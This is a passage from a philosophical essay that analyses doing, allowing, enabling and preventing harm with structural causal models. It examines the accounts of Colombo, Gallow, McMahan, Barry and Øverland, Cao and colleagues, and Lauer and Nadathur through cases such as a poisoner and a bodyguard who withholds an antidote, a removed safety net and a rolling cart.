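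The definitions also give the right answers in Quinn's two cases about Henry and the bomb, where Bennett's test went wrong. Let M = 1 if Henry moves and E = 1 if the bomb explodes. In the first case, dust will set off the bomb unless he moves, so E = 1 − M. When M takes its default value of 0, E = 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and Henry allows the death by staying still. In the second case, a motion detector sets off the bomb, so E = M. When M takes its default value, E = 0, and Henry does harm by moving.

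The physical reading also handles the mountain rescue cases, provided that the model includes keeping still as an option. Let R = 0 if the rescue worker stays where she is, R = 1 if she drives on, and R = 2 if she frees Charlie. In the first case, Charlie dies unless R = 2. He therefore dies at the default, R = 0, so driving on allows his death. In the second case, driving on pushes the boulder onto him, and he dies only if R = 1. He lives at the default, so pushing the boulder is doing harm. If the model of the first case included only driving on and freeing Charlie, the physical reading would supply no default, since both involve movement. Choosing R = 2 as the default would turn driving on into doing harm.

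Colombo's definition handles other cases less well. It implies that Bennett's man who stays sitting on someone's chest merely allows her to suffocate, because staying put is the default and her death is deviant. It also implies that Foot's absent actor only allows the performance to go badly, which is the opposite of Foot's verdict. On the physical reading, staying still cannot count as doing harm when the victim is expected to be unharmed.

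Harms that come in degrees raise a different difficulty. Hitchcock describes a bodyguard whose weak antidote does not save a poisoned man but makes his death painless. In a reversed version, Alice's poison would kill the man painlessly, but Carol adds a substance that is harmless by itself and makes the poison agonizing. Let X = 1 if Carol adds it, and let D be 0 if the man lives, 1 if he dies painlessly and 2 if he dies in pain. Then D = A × (1 + X), which is 2 in the actual case. With X at its default, D = 1, which is still deviant, so Carol counts as merely allowing the painful death, which is clearly wrong.

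We can correct the verdict by giving the pain its own variable, P = A × X. With X at its default, P = 0, so Carol does harm by causing the pain. This repair is reasonable, but it means the definition works only when the model separates each harm from the others. The definition also relies on but-for dependence, so it fails to classify Alice's act at all if a second poisoner was ready to take her place.

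### Oxygen, digestion and the bodyguard

Colombo's definitions count too many things as allowing harm. For example, a dropped cigarette starts a fire only if there is oxygen. Let C = 1 if someone drops the cigarette, O = 1 if there is oxygen and F = 1 if there is a fire, so that F = C × O. The defaults are C = 0, O = 1 and F = 0. With C at its default there is no fire, so the network from the cigarette to the fire is self-contained. With O at its default there is still a fire, because the cigarette was dropped, so the network from the oxygen to the fire is not self-contained. The definitions therefore count the oxygen as allowing the fire, just as they count the bodyguard's omission as allowing the man's death. They also count the man's digestion, which carried the poison into his blood, as allowing his death.

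Colombo follows Hitchcock in treating a variable at its default value as a background condition. There is normally oxygen in the air, so its presence is a background condition and not a case of allowing the fire. This rule works for oxygen and digestion, but it also counts the bodyguard's withholding of the antidote as a background condition, because withholding is the default on the physical reading. Changing the defaults does not easily make her case one of allowing again, as the four possible assignments show.

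| Default for the bodyguard | Default for the man | Result with the bodyguard at her default | Network | Verdict without the filter | Verdict with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| withholds | lives | he dies (deviant) | not self-contained | allows harm | background condition |
| withholds | dies | he dies (default) | self-contained | does harm | background condition |
| gives | lives | he lives (default) | self-contained | does harm | does harm |
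| gives | dies | he lives (deviant) | not self-contained | allows harm | allows harm |

If giving the antidote is the default, perhaps because it is her job, she does harm just as Alice does. With the filter in place, she allows harm only on the last assignment, where the man's death is also the default. But on that assignment Alice's network is no longer self-contained, because the man lives when A takes its default value and his survival is now deviant, so Alice too would merely allow his death.

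To get both verdicts, we would have to treat his survival as the default when judging Alice and his death as the default when judging the bodyguard. Colombo does something similar to distinguish a neighbor who neglects someone's plants from the Queen, who also fails to water them, and concedes that it is "not particularly elegant". Changing the default has some justification, since a man who has already drunk poison can be expected to die. But choosing a different default for each person we judge comes close to deciding in advance who did harm.

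A constraint against doing harm can avoid this problem by dropping the filter, as Colombo's final definitions do. The constraint applies only to agents, so it needs no separate rule to exclude oxygen or digestion. Strangers who had no antidote could not have prevented the death, so their conduct makes no difference to it. Without the filter, the bodyguard allows harm on the first assignment, where the defaults are that she stays still and the man survives, so the constraint does not apply to her.

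### Doing as producing

Another way to separate Alice from the bodyguard is to say that Alice produced the death. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) distinguishes two relations that people call causation, but-for dependence and production. In production, a cause brings about its effect through a continuous chain of events. De Vreese and Weber's *Conceptual Analysis of Causation* (2008) reports that Hall regards these as fundamentally different relations.

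Hall's main evidence comes from double prevention, in which one event prevents something that would have prevented the outcome. The outcome depends on that event, but there may be no chain of the right kind between them. Omissions are similar, in that the man's death depends on the bodyguard withholding the antidote although no process runs from her to him. If doing harm means producing it, Alice does harm and the bodyguard does not.

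*Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow 2018) defines production within causal models, without appealing to energy or momentum. A variable Y locally depends on one of its direct causes if, according to the equation for Y alone, changing that cause would change Y while Y's other direct causes keep their actual values. X produces Z if there is a path from X to Z on which every variable has a deviant value, and each variable after the first would locally have taken a default value if the one before it had. Alice's poisoning produces the death, since A = 1 and D = 1 are both deviant and D would be 0 if A were 0. The bodyguard's omission does not produce the death, since B = 0 is a default value.

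#### Production depends on the model

The trouble is that adding or removing variables can change what produces what, even when both models are accurate. Gallow shows this with networks of idealized neurons, which either fire (1) or stay dormant (0), dormancy being the default. Suppose neuron X fires and stops Y from firing, and Y would have stopped Z. Two more neurons, U and V, also fire, and would normally stimulate Z and Y. The equations are

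Y = V × (1 − X) and Z = U × (1 − Y).

With U, V and X all equal to 1, Y = 1 × (1 − 1) = 0 and Z = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The only path from X to Z passes through Y, which takes a default value, so X does not produce Z.

Gallow allows us to simplify an accurate model in two ways. We may drop a variable from the context by writing its actual value into the equations, as long as every remaining equation still permits each value of the variable on its left. We may also drop an intermediate variable that has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, as long as that cause doesn't also affect the effect directly and the remaining equations pass the same test. Dropping U and V leaves Y = 1 − X and Z = 1 − Y. Dropping Y then leaves

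Z = 1 − (1 − X) = X.

Now X is a direct cause of Z, both have deviant values, and X produces Z. Nothing about the neurons has changed.

This would be a serious defect in a constraint on producing harm. Both models predict that, in these circumstances, Z fires if X does and stays dormant if X does not, so the consequences of the two options would rank the same under either model. Yet if X's firing were someone's harmful act, a constraint based on production would forbid it under one model and permit it under the other. A person could escape the constraint by describing the act in more detail. The prohibition might also lapse without anyone intending it, because a better forecasting model included one more intermediate step.

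Such cases may be common. Jonathan Schaffer, whom Gallow cites, argued that pulling a trigger often involves double prevention. In many guns, a catch holds back a compressed spring, and pulling the trigger moves the catch out of the way. The gunman does not produce his victim's death if the model includes the catch and treats the absence of anything holding back the spring as a default, but he does if the model omits the catch. We could restore production by classifying the catch's release as deviant, since a catch normally stays in place, but whether the gunman killed someone should not depend on how we classify a part of the gun he may not know about.

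Colombo's definitions have the same weakness. In the full neuron model, the network from X to Z includes Y. With X at its default of 0, Y = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained. In the simplified model, Z = X, and the network is self-contained. If Z = 1 stood for a death, X's firing would count as allowing harm in the full model and as doing harm in the simplified one.

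#### Weakening production

Gallow's answer is to weaken production until these simplifications no longer change the verdict. The resulting relation, productive causation, holds when a causal path leads from one variable to the other. To check whether a path is causal, we assign each variable on it an alternative value and apply three conditions:

- Each variable after the first depends on the one before it. If the earlier variable had taken its alternative value, the later one would have taken its own. This dependence is local when both variables have deviant values and default alternatives, and otherwise holds in the model as a whole.
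- The first and last variables have deviant values and default alternatives.
- If an active side route leaves the path at one variable and rejoins it at another, both of those variables have deviant values and default alternatives. A side route is active if, with the variables between those two on the path held at their alternative values, changing the first to its alternative also changes some direct cause of the second that is off the path.

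Unlike production, productive causation can pass through default values in the middle of a path, so X is a productive cause of Z in both the full and the simplified models. In the poisoning, Alice's act is a productive cause of the death, but the bodyguard's omission is not, because it is a default. Gallow leaves open whether dependence without a causal path should also count as causation, and a constraint on productive causation doesn't have to settle that question.

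Productive causation is a better basis for a constraint than production. It gives the gunman the same status whether or not the model includes the catch, as it should, because people do not usually change their opinion of a shooting when they learn how triggers work. However, it does not distinguish producing a harm from preventing something that would have stopped it. Someone who removes a barrier protecting a victim may therefore fall into the same category as Alice, although Foot classified removing a barrier as allowing harm.

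*How to trace a causal process* (Gallow 2023) develops a later, different theory with two ways to trace what follows from a cause. We may follow all and only its deviant consequences, or all its potential consequences, including those that are not deviant. Gallow says that adding variables to a model never requires us to retract a causal claim based on this theory. A constraint built on the theory would at least not lapse when a model became more detailed. But the theory still relies on something like the distinction between default and deviant values.

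### Do the defaults presuppose the verdicts?

Every successful verdict so far depends on the defaults, so a critic may suspect that we choose the defaults to suit the verdicts. Colombo considers the objection that her model merely builds an intuitive understanding of doing and allowing into the values of the variables, and she is willing to concede it. Her defaults include moral expectations as well as physical ones. On her account, someone who thinks a doctor's main duty is to respect a patient's wishes could treat a requested lethal injection as the default and so classify it as allowing death.

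She replies that the model describes how people use the distinction, which includes explaining why they disagree. She illustrates this with a well-known problem from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. A program will save 200 of them in one version and let 400 die in the other, which is the same outcome. In both versions, the alternative is a gamble with a one-in-three chance that everybody lives and a two-in-three chance that everybody dies. People still tend to prefer the certain program when the problem describes lives saved, and the gamble when it describes deaths.

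Colombo suggests that the wording changes the default. Let P = 1 if someone chooses the certain program, with P = 0 as the default, and let L = 1 if the 400 people die. Suppose the gamble would have paid off, so that L = P. The word "saving" suggests that the 400 will die unless someone helps them, which makes L = 1 the default. L then takes its deviant value, 0, when P takes its default value, so choosing the program allows the deaths. The word "dying" suggests that they would otherwise live, which makes L = 0 the default. The network is then self-contained, so choosing the same program does harm.

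The explanation is ingenious, but it assumes that the gamble pays off. Two times out of three, the 400 would die under the gamble too, so their deaths would not depend on the choice. Colombo also cites an experiment by Jou, Shanteau and Harris, in which preference reversals became significantly less common when a background story said there was only enough of a cure for 200 people. She takes this to show that defaults are more stable when people know more about a case. However, the experiment measured which program people chose, not whether they thought of the choice as killing or letting die, so it supports her explanation only indirectly.

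Colombo concludes that there may sometimes be no fact of the matter about whether someone did harm or allowed it. This is a tenable view of how people talk, but it is awkward for a constraint, because two people who accept the same equations and the same rule could reach opposite conclusions about whether an act is permissible, and the model would not settle the disagreement. Gallow's explanation of why we need a concept like production has a related problem, because it assumes that we trace a bad outcome back to a wrongful act and count wrongful acts as deviant. That may make sense when we assign blame afterward, but a constraint is supposed to help determine whether the act is wrong in the first place.

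The objection is weaker against the purely physical reading. We can usually tell whether someone moved without first deciding whether she did harm, and the rule could have given the wrong answers about Henry. It does give the wrong answer about the man on someone's chest, which counts against it but also shows that it does not simply restate our intuitions.

#### Nappo's criticism

Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, argues that adding a normality ordering to causal models does not solve the problem that motivated it. The paper criticizes Halpern's 2008 rule, which excludes alternative worlds that are less normal than the actual one.

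In one of Nappo's examples, an automatic switch sends a train at random either through the mountains or along the sea. An obstruction blocks the sea line, but the switch points to the mountains and the train arrives. The position of the switch seems clearly to be a cause of the arrival, yet neither position is more frequent, more proper or more natural than the other. If we rank the world in which the train arrives as more normal, because trains usually arrive, we can't compare it with the world in which the switch points to the sea, and the switch no longer counts as a cause. To get the right answer we have to rank the two worlds equally, and Nappo sees no reason to do so except that it gives the right answer.

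In another example, the obstruction is on the mountain line and engineers remove it just in time. Removing it is unusual in one sense, since they would otherwise be at rest, but normal in another, since it is their job. Nappo supposes that they activate the removal system routinely, even when they are fairly sure the line is clear. People would still judge that activating it prevented an accident on the day the line was blocked, but a ranking that treated routine actions as normal would imply that it didn't. Defenders of the ranking can always say that another kind of normality matters more here, which Nappo criticizes as "reverse-engineering" the ranking from the verdict.

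These examples are less of a problem for Hitchcock's account of causation, because he never has to deny that the engineers prevented the accident. Whichever value we choose as their default, the absence of an accident depends on what they did. If removing the obstruction is deviant, the dependence is parasitic, and Hitchcock takes no position on whether it is causation. If removing it is the default, the network is self-contained and their action is a cause.

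The choice of default is a bigger problem for Colombo's definitions, because changing a default can turn doing into allowing. How big a problem it is depends on which kinds of default we accept. The random switch has no natural resting position, but people can nearly always keep still, so a model of human conduct can usually include a physical default. The case of the engineers is harder because, once habits and duties can also set defaults, the different kinds can conflict, and neither Colombo nor Hitchcock gives a rule for choosing among them.

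Nappo concludes that structural equation models can represent causal structure, but that no theory built on them, with or without defaults, can give a complete account of what caused what. Someone who accepts this could drop the defaults and keep the equations for prediction, but would then need another way to distinguish the poisoning from the bodyguard's omission when writing a constraint that forbids the first and permits the second.

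## How can enabling harm and preventing it be defined?

Physical defaults separate Alice from the bodyguard, who stays in her chair. They are less help when someone acts to remove something that was protecting the victim. In an example from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a self-standing net underneath him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man dies. The enemy only removed a barrier to a fall that had already begun. Foot called this enabling and counted it as a way of allowing harm, yet the enemy seems to have killed the man.

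### A model of barrier removal

Four variables are enough for cases of this kind. Let T = 1 if there is a threat, X = 1 if the agent removes the barrier, R = 1 if the barrier is in place and D = 1 if the victim dies. The barrier is in place unless the agent removes it, and the victim dies if there is a threat and no barrier, so

R = 1 − X and D = T × (1 − R).

With T = 1 and X = 1, R = 1 − 1 = 0 and D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. If the enemy had left the net alone, R would have been 1 and D would have been 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. The death therefore depends on the enemy's action, but only by double prevention, since he prevented the net from preventing the death.

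On Colombo's definitions, he does harm. Leaving a net alone takes no movement, so X defaults to 0. A net stays where it is until something moves it, so R defaults to 1. D defaults to 0. When X is at its default, R is too. When R is at its default and T is at its actual value, D is also at its default. The network from X to D is therefore self-contained. Leaving R out of the model doesn't change this result, because the equation is then D = T × X, and D is still 0 when X is 0.

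The calculation does not depend on the enemy's motives or the kind of barrier, so removing any barrier that would otherwise have stayed in place counts as doing harm. That is the right result for the enemy, and also for the gunman whose trigger releases a catch. It looks wrong in two other cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In one, a doctor has just connected a patient to a respirator when five more arrive who will die without it, and she unplugs him to save them. In the other, a woman learns that her accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of her income to save people in a remote village, and she phones to stop him. Both seem clearly to be cases of allowing harm. But the respirator and the money are each a barrier to someone's death, and each woman removes that barrier, so the equations and values are the same as for the enemy.

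Physical defaults do classify one kind of withdrawal as allowing. Suppose a nurse keeps a patient alive by squeezing a bag of air by hand, and let H = 1 if she keeps squeezing. Then D = T × (1 − H). Squeezing takes movement, so H defaults to 0. At that default D = 1, which is deviant, so the network is not self-contained and a nurse who stops squeezing allows the death. But if a machine does the squeezing and she stops it by flipping a switch, she counts as doing harm. It is hard to believe that using a machine instead of squeezing by hand changes letting die into killing.

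### Whose barrier was it?

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan (1993) argues that someone who removes a barrier merely allows harm if and only if she provided the barrier herself and it either still needs something from her or has not yet started to work. The doctor provided the respirator, which needs continuing support, so she lets the patient die. The woman's money had not yet reached the village, so she lets the villagers die. The enemy did not provide the net, so he does harm. A firefighter who moves his own net to catch five other people merely lets the first man die. McMahan also accepts that one person can act on another's behalf, so it makes no difference if a second firefighter moves the net.

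To apply McMahan's rule, we would have to record in the causal model who supplied each barrier, even though that fact plays no part in the model's predictions. The man dies if someone takes the net away, whoever brought it, so the provider does not appear in the equation for D. A model built only to forecast consequences would have no reason to include the provider.

These facts may also be moral ones. *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) points out that McMahan counts aid as still needing its provider if it uses "resources that properly belong to the Provider", even when the provider doesn't have to do anything more to keep it going. The paper argues that resources properly belong to someone when he may rightfully use them. If so, McMahan classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible, and those cases can't help to show that letting die is easier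 to justify than killing.

According to the paper, people let something happen only if it would happen unless something changed, and they know they could make that change but decide not to. Unplugging a respirator changes something, so it causes death whoever owns the machine. In 1993 the British Law Lords allowed doctors to remove the feeding tube of Tony Bland, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and treated the removal as letting him die. The paper argues that removing the tube caused his death, although declining to replace an empty bag of nutrition would only have let him die. This agrees with the self-contained test. The result fits the paper's view that killing is no harder to justify than letting die, but anyone who wants a constraint against doing harm has to explain why the doctors did not breach it.

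The charge of circularity against McMahan's rule succeeds only if owning a barrier just means being permitted to remove it. But a model could record who owns a respirator without anyone first deciding whether switching it off is permissible. Relying on ownership does create another problem. Suppose an executioner opens the trapdoor beneath an innocent man who has a noose around his neck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, if the trapdoor is the executioner's own, keeping it shut uses his resources, and McMahan's rule may then imply that he merely lets the man hang.

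Default values can also depend on ownership. *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm* (Woollard, 2019) describes a boulder rolling toward a trapped man, Victor, whose car is in its path and would stop it. Bob drives the car away, and the boulder kills Victor. Woollard holds that Bob does harm because, by default, other people leave alone the property we are using. If the car had been Bob's, he would only have allowed the death.

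Colombo's definitions reproduce both verdicts if the default for R depends on who owns the car. If Victor owns it, R defaults to 1, and the calculation is the same as for the net. If Bob owns it and nobody is entitled to expect it to stay, R defaults to 0. When X = 0, R = 1, which is now deviant, so the network is not self-contained and Bob allows the death. But if the model omits R, then D = T × X, and Bob counts as doing harm by driving off in his own car.

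### Is enabling harm as hard to justify as doing it?

How much this matters depends on the moral status of enabling. Quinn and Bennett classified every removal of a barrier as doing harm. Samuel Rickless argues that enabling is always a way of allowing harm, and is no harder to justify than other ways of allowing it. He thinks the enemy's malice distorts our judgment, and that a passer-by who moved the net from under one man to catch five others would only have let the one die. He treats the hanging differently because no threat to the man existed until the trapdoor opened. This is a sensible view of a hanging, and would presumably apply to a gunman too, but the equations don't capture it. The noose was around the man's neck before the executioner acted, just as the other man was falling before his enemy acted, so a modeler could reasonably set T = 1 in both cases.

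In *Are Enabling and Allowing Harm Morally Equivalent?*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2015) argues that enabling harm is harder to justify than allowing it. In some of his cases, people act on a reasonable belief that an obstacle to harm will stay in place. Such a belief could matter in the net example. A man who jumps because he sees a net is worse off if someone removes it than if there had never been one, since without a net he might have waited for a ladder.

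Barry, Lindauer and Øverland (2014), in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, treat enabling as a category separate from doing and allowing. An agent does harm if some action of hers is relevant to it and a complete causal process links that action to the harm. She enables harm if there is a relevant action but no complete process, and allows it if there is neither. If John pushes a cart down a hill and it hits Tom, he does harm, because a process runs from John through the cart to Tom. If the cart is already rolling toward a rock that would stop it, and John takes the rock away, he enables harm, because no process runs from John through the cart. In a later book, Barry and Øverland add that people should sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid allowing it.

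The difficulty is defining a complete process. Suppose a rock is holding the cart's wheel at the top of the hill, and someone removes the rock. Barry and Øverland count this as doing harm, because it releases energy stored in the cart. Yet the equations are the same as for the rolling cart, except that T = 1 now means the cart will roll if nothing holds it. Woollard asks what the transfer and the release of energy have in common, and points out that a bank transfer or a new law can also belong to an unbroken sequence. A modeler would have to label each link as part of a process or not, and Barry and Øverland give no general rule for this.

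Their evidence that enabling is a separate category comes from three studies of the cart cases. In each study, 240 online participants in the United States each read one of eight versions. John pushed the cart, removed the rock, put down a rock that stopped Tom from getting out of the way, or failed to put a rock in the cart's path. Either he knew that Tom would be hurt and could easily have avoided it, or he couldn't have known. Participants in the first study chose between "doing harm" and "allowing harm". The second study added "enabling harm" to the choices, and the third asked participants to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that John should compensate Tom.

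| What John did | Did he know? | "Doing" (two choices) | "Enabling" (three choices) | Should compensate (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed the cart | yes | 83% | 13% | 6.17 |
| Pushed the cart | no | 57% | 53% | 4.87 |
| Removed the rock | yes | 63% | 37% | 5.87 |
| Removed the rock | no | 20% | 63% | 2.50 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | yes | 60% | 53% | 6.00 |
| Blocked Tom's escape | no | 40% | 77% | 2.60 |
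| Failed to place a rock | yes | 10% | 20% | 4.27 |
| Failed to place a rock | no | 7% | 17% | 2.63 |

Participants most often chose "enabling" whenever John removed the rock or blocked Tom's escape. But when he knowingly removed the rock, only one more participant chose "enabling" than "doing", and 30% chose "allowing". "Enabling" was also the most common answer when he innocently pushed the cart, even though that is a very clear case of doing harm. People seem to use the word partly to indicate that someone was not at fault.

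The results give Rickless's view some support, since what John knew had a large effect on whether people said he did harm by removing the rock. But they are also evidence against it as a description of ordinary judgment, because people thought John owed much more compensation for knowingly removing a rock than for knowingly failing to place one, and about as much as for knowingly pushing the cart.

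### Enabling as making someone able

*A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models* (Cao, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines enabling without reference to whether a process is complete. The paper aims to explain what English verbs mean, but its definitions use the same kind of model that a constraint would. Each variable in the model has a time, and its direct causes come exactly one step earlier. Each agent has variables for her mental states and actions, and her mental states directly affect only her own mental states and actions.

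Let α be an agent, X = x an event, Z = z an outcome and t a time.

- CAN(α, Z = z, t) holds if there are two courses of action for α, starting at t, such that making α follow one would give Z = z and making α follow the other would give Z a different value.
- CAUSE(X = x, α, Z = z, t) holds if X = x and Z = z both happen and there is an alternative value x′ with two properties. Setting X to x′ would change both what α does from t onward and the value of Z. Setting X to x′ while making α act as she actually did would still give Z = z.
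- ENABLE(X = x, α, Z = z, t) holds if X = x happens, CAN(α, Z = z, t) is true, and there is an alternative value x′ such that setting X to x′ would make CAN(α, Z = z, t) false.
- PREVENT(X = x, α, Z = z, t) holds if X = x happens, CAN(α, Z = z, t) is false, and there is an alternative value x′ such that setting X to x′ would make CAN(α, Z = z, t) true.

The definitions distinguish getting someone to do harm from putting her in a position to do it. Suppose a blackmailer threatens Alice to make her poison a man's drink. Let K = 1 if he threatens her, A = 1 if she poisons the drink, B = 1 if the bodyguard gives an antidote, and D = 1 if the man dies. Then A = K and D = A × (1 − B), and here B = 0. Setting K to 0 gives A = 0 and D = 0, but setting K to 0 while keeping A at 1 gives D = 1. The threat therefore causes Alice to kill the man but does not enable her to, because she could have poisoned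 him or spared him without it.

Now take the original case and ask whether the bodyguard's restraint enables Alice to kill the man.

| | D if Alice poisons | D if Alice does not | Can Alice bring about the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodyguard withholds the antidote (B = 0) | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Bodyguard gives the antidote (B = 1) | 0 | 0 | no |

The bodyguard withholds the antidote, Alice can bring about the death, and she could not have done so if the bodyguard had given it, so all three conditions of ENABLE hold. They would also hold if the antidote had been in the glass from the start and the bodyguard had poured it out. ENABLE therefore does not distinguish removing a barrier from not putting one up.

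ENABLE and PREVENT are defined as opposites, so if X = x enables an agent to bring something about, some other value of X would have prevented her from doing so. Conversely, whenever someone could have prevented an agent from doing harm and didn't, the omission satisfies ENABLE. A constraint against enabling harm in this sense would require people to prevent every harmful act that they could make impossible.

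Unexpectedly, the definition also implies that Alice's poisoning of the drink enables the bodyguard to bring about the man's death, just as the bodyguard's restraint enables Alice. Because the drink is poisoned, the bodyguard can bring about the death by sitting still or avoid it by getting up. Without the poison, the man would live whatever the bodyguard did. The definition also counts the man's working digestion as enabling Alice.

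Since CAN requires an agent, the definitions don't cover the falling man or the rolling cart, and Cao and colleagues accept that purely physical events are outside their scope. One could extend the definitions by asking whether the threat T, instead of an agent, makes a difference to the outcome. The enemy would then count as enabling the fall to kill the man, but so would a bystander who had a net and didn't put it out.

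PREVENT is useful because it can describe what the antidote did in the story of the King's coffee. The assassin could have poisoned the King without the antidote but not with it, so the antidote prevented her from killing him, even though she had no wish to. It seemed odd to say that the antidote saved him, because there was no poison in the cup.

### How people use the verbs

Cao and colleagues tested this reading of "prevent" as one of three predictions. They recruited 80 native English speakers in the United States and excluded eight who failed attention checks. Participants watched seven videos, each under ten seconds long, in which a farmer stands in a hallway between an apple and a banana. A rock may block the way to the apple, and a wizard may place the rock, remove it or do nothing. The farmer walks toward the fruit he prefers and turns back if the rock stops him. Varying the rock,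 the wizard and the farmer's preference would give eight videos, but two look identical because viewers can't tell which fruit he prefers when the rock stays in place.

After each video, participants judged whether sentences such as "The disappearance of the rock enabled the farmer to reach the apple" were accurate. The sentences used nine verbs: "cause", "get" and "make" for causing; "enable", "let" and "allow" for enabling; and "prevent", "stop" and "block" for preventing. Each participant saw the same four verbs after every video.

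Cao and colleagues predicted that all three groups of verbs could apply to omissions, that enabling verbs do not imply that the outcome happened, and that preventing verbs do not imply that the outcome would otherwise have happened. Theories that require a physical connection between cause and effect conflict with the first prediction, and earlier accounts by Phillip Wolff, Ari Beller and their colleagues conflict with the other two. The results supported all three predictions. For example, many participants accepted that the rock's disappearance enabled the farmer to reach the apple even when he went to the banana instead, and that the rock prevented him from reaching the apple even when he was already walking the other way.

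Hardly anyone accepted the matching verbs when a formula was false, but people did not always accept them when it was true. Cao and colleagues suggest that some people may give the verbs a stronger meaning, or infer from "enabled" that the farmer did reach the apple even though the word does not strictly imply it. The formulas are therefore better as necessary conditions for using the verbs than as complete definitions. They are also all-or-nothing, so they cannot represent someone who makes a harm somewhat easier to commit.

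The evidence about omissions is weaker support for these definitions than it looks. When the wizard did nothing, the sentences described the "absence" or "presence" of the rock and did not mention him. People could accept that the absence of a rock allowed the farmer to pass without accepting that the wizard enabled him to pass by standing there. The experiment also involved fruit rather than injury, and the cart studies suggest that people choose these words differently when someone has been hurt and someone may be to blame.

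The finding about outcomes matters more for a constraint. Someone who is enabled to do harm may never do it, so a definition of enabling harm would also have to require that the harm happens. A constraint without this requirement would forbid selling a kitchen knife to anyone who had no other way to stab someone.

### Necessity, sufficiency and preconditions

An earlier paper, *A causal model theory of the meaning of cause, enable, and prevent* (Sloman, Barbey and Hotaling, 2009), takes "A causes B" to mean that the causal model has a link from A to B. "A enables B" adds that A is necessary for B and that B has an alternative cause. "A prevents B" means that there is a link and that A makes B less likely. On this theory, the bodyguard enables the death by withholding the antidote, because the man can die only if she withholds it, and the poison is an alternative cause. But he can also die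 only if there is poison, and the missing antidote is an alternative cause if causing requires only a link, so both women enable the death and both cause it.

Eugenia Goldvarg and Philip Johnson-Laird define "enable" and "prevent" by the combinations of events they permit. In the strong sense of "enable", as Barry and colleagues explain it, "A enables B" rules out only B without A. The man never dies without poison, but he can survive it if he gets the antidote. He never dies if he gets the antidote, but he can survive without it if there is no poison. Poison and the lack of an antidote therefore both enable his death, so this definition also does not distinguish between the two women.

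Lauer and Nadathur (2018), in *Sufficiency causatives*, argue that "cause" expresses causal necessity and "make" expresses causal sufficiency. Variables in their models can be undetermined as well as true or false, so the models can show what follows from an incomplete set of background facts. An event is causally sufficient for an outcome if the equations give the outcome when the event is added to the background facts, but not from the background facts alone. It is causally necessary if the outcome no longer follows once we change the event or any of the background facts on which the outcome depends, whatever else we fill in. They tentatively group "enable" with "cause", but leave a proper account of it to later work.

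In one of Lauer and Nadathur's examples, an earthquake damages a lighthouse's foundation, and a storm brings the lighthouse down ten years later. People would naturally say that the storm made the lighthouse collapse, but not that the earthquake did. Lauer and Nadathur explain this by allowing the background to include only facts that are settled at the time of the cause. The damage was settled when the storm came, so the storm was sufficient for the collapse. The earthquake was only necessary, because the storm was not yet settled when it struck.

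The poisoning has the same structure. When Alice poisons the drink, it is still open whether the bodyguard will give the antidote. A = 1 but B is undetermined, so D = 1 × (1 − B) is undetermined too, and the poisoning is necessary but not sufficient for the death. By the time the bodyguard decides, A = 1 is already fixed. Withholding the antidote sets B = 0, which gives D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, so withholding it is sufficient. A constraint against acts that are sufficient for a death would therefore have the awkward result of applying to the bodyguard and not to Alice. Lauer and Nadathur were not proposing a moral rule, but the example shows that the last contribution is often the sufficient one in their sense.

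Lauer and Nadathur's treatment of free choice is more promising. Suppose a strict father finally gives permission to dance to children who are eager to do so. Given their eagerness, the permission is sufficient for the dancing, yet nobody would say that he made them dance. Lauer and Nadathur therefore let variables for free decisions change at any step, and say that someone made an outcome happen only if it would have followed however those variables changed. Now suppose someone unlocks a door for a killer. Let W = 1 if the killer wants to go in, X = 1 if the door is unlocked, and D = 1 if the victim dies, so that D = W × X. W could still change to 0, so unlocking the door doesn't make the victim die. A cart's rolling isn't a free decision, so removing the rock in front of it does make Tom's injury happen. A constraint could therefore treat enabling another person's crime more leniently than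 exposing someone to a rolling cart. It still wouldn't distinguish removing the rock from failing to place one, because either is sufficient for the injury once the cart is rolling.

Baglini and Bar-Asher Siegal (2020), in *Direct Causation*, object that no single condition is sufficient for an effect. On their view, only a set of conditions is sufficient, and each condition in the set is necessary. The poison and the missing antidote would then each be necessary and would be sufficient together, which restores the symmetry between the two women.

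Another approach is to ask whether an event put the condition in place. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, by Camilo Sarmiento and colleagues, uses a formal language that separates facts about the state of the world from the events that change them. They suggest that enabling an action means supplying one of its preconditions. Unlocking the door supplies a precondition for the killer's entry. If supplying a precondition requires an event, someone who merely leaves an unlocked door as it is supplies nothing, and neither does the bodyguard who stays in her chair. Removing a barrier would then count as enabling, but failing to raise one would not.

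This has the drawback of relying on the difference between acting and not acting. Bennett complained that Quinn never explained that difference, although a modeler who has already listed the possible events has in practice drawn it. It also groups Alice with the enemy who took away the net, since by poisoning the drink she too supplies a condition for a later event, the man's drinking it, to be fatal. And it fails to distinguish the enemy from a firefighter who moves his own net to catch five other people.

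## How is harm itself defined in these models, and does that separate doing from allowing?

The definitions so far take the man's death as the harm and classify each woman's conduct by how it relates to that death. Another approach is to start by defining what it means to harm someone. If the bodyguard did not harm the man by withholding the antidote, a constraint could forbid harming people without a separate definition of doing.

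### Worse off than what?

Most definitions of harm compare a person's welfare with some baseline. On the standard counterfactual comparative account (Carlson 2018), an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had it not occurred. Alice harms the man because he would have lived if she had left his drink alone. The bodyguard also harms him because he would have lived if she had given him the antidote. The account is but-for dependence plus a measure of welfare, so it treats the two women alike.

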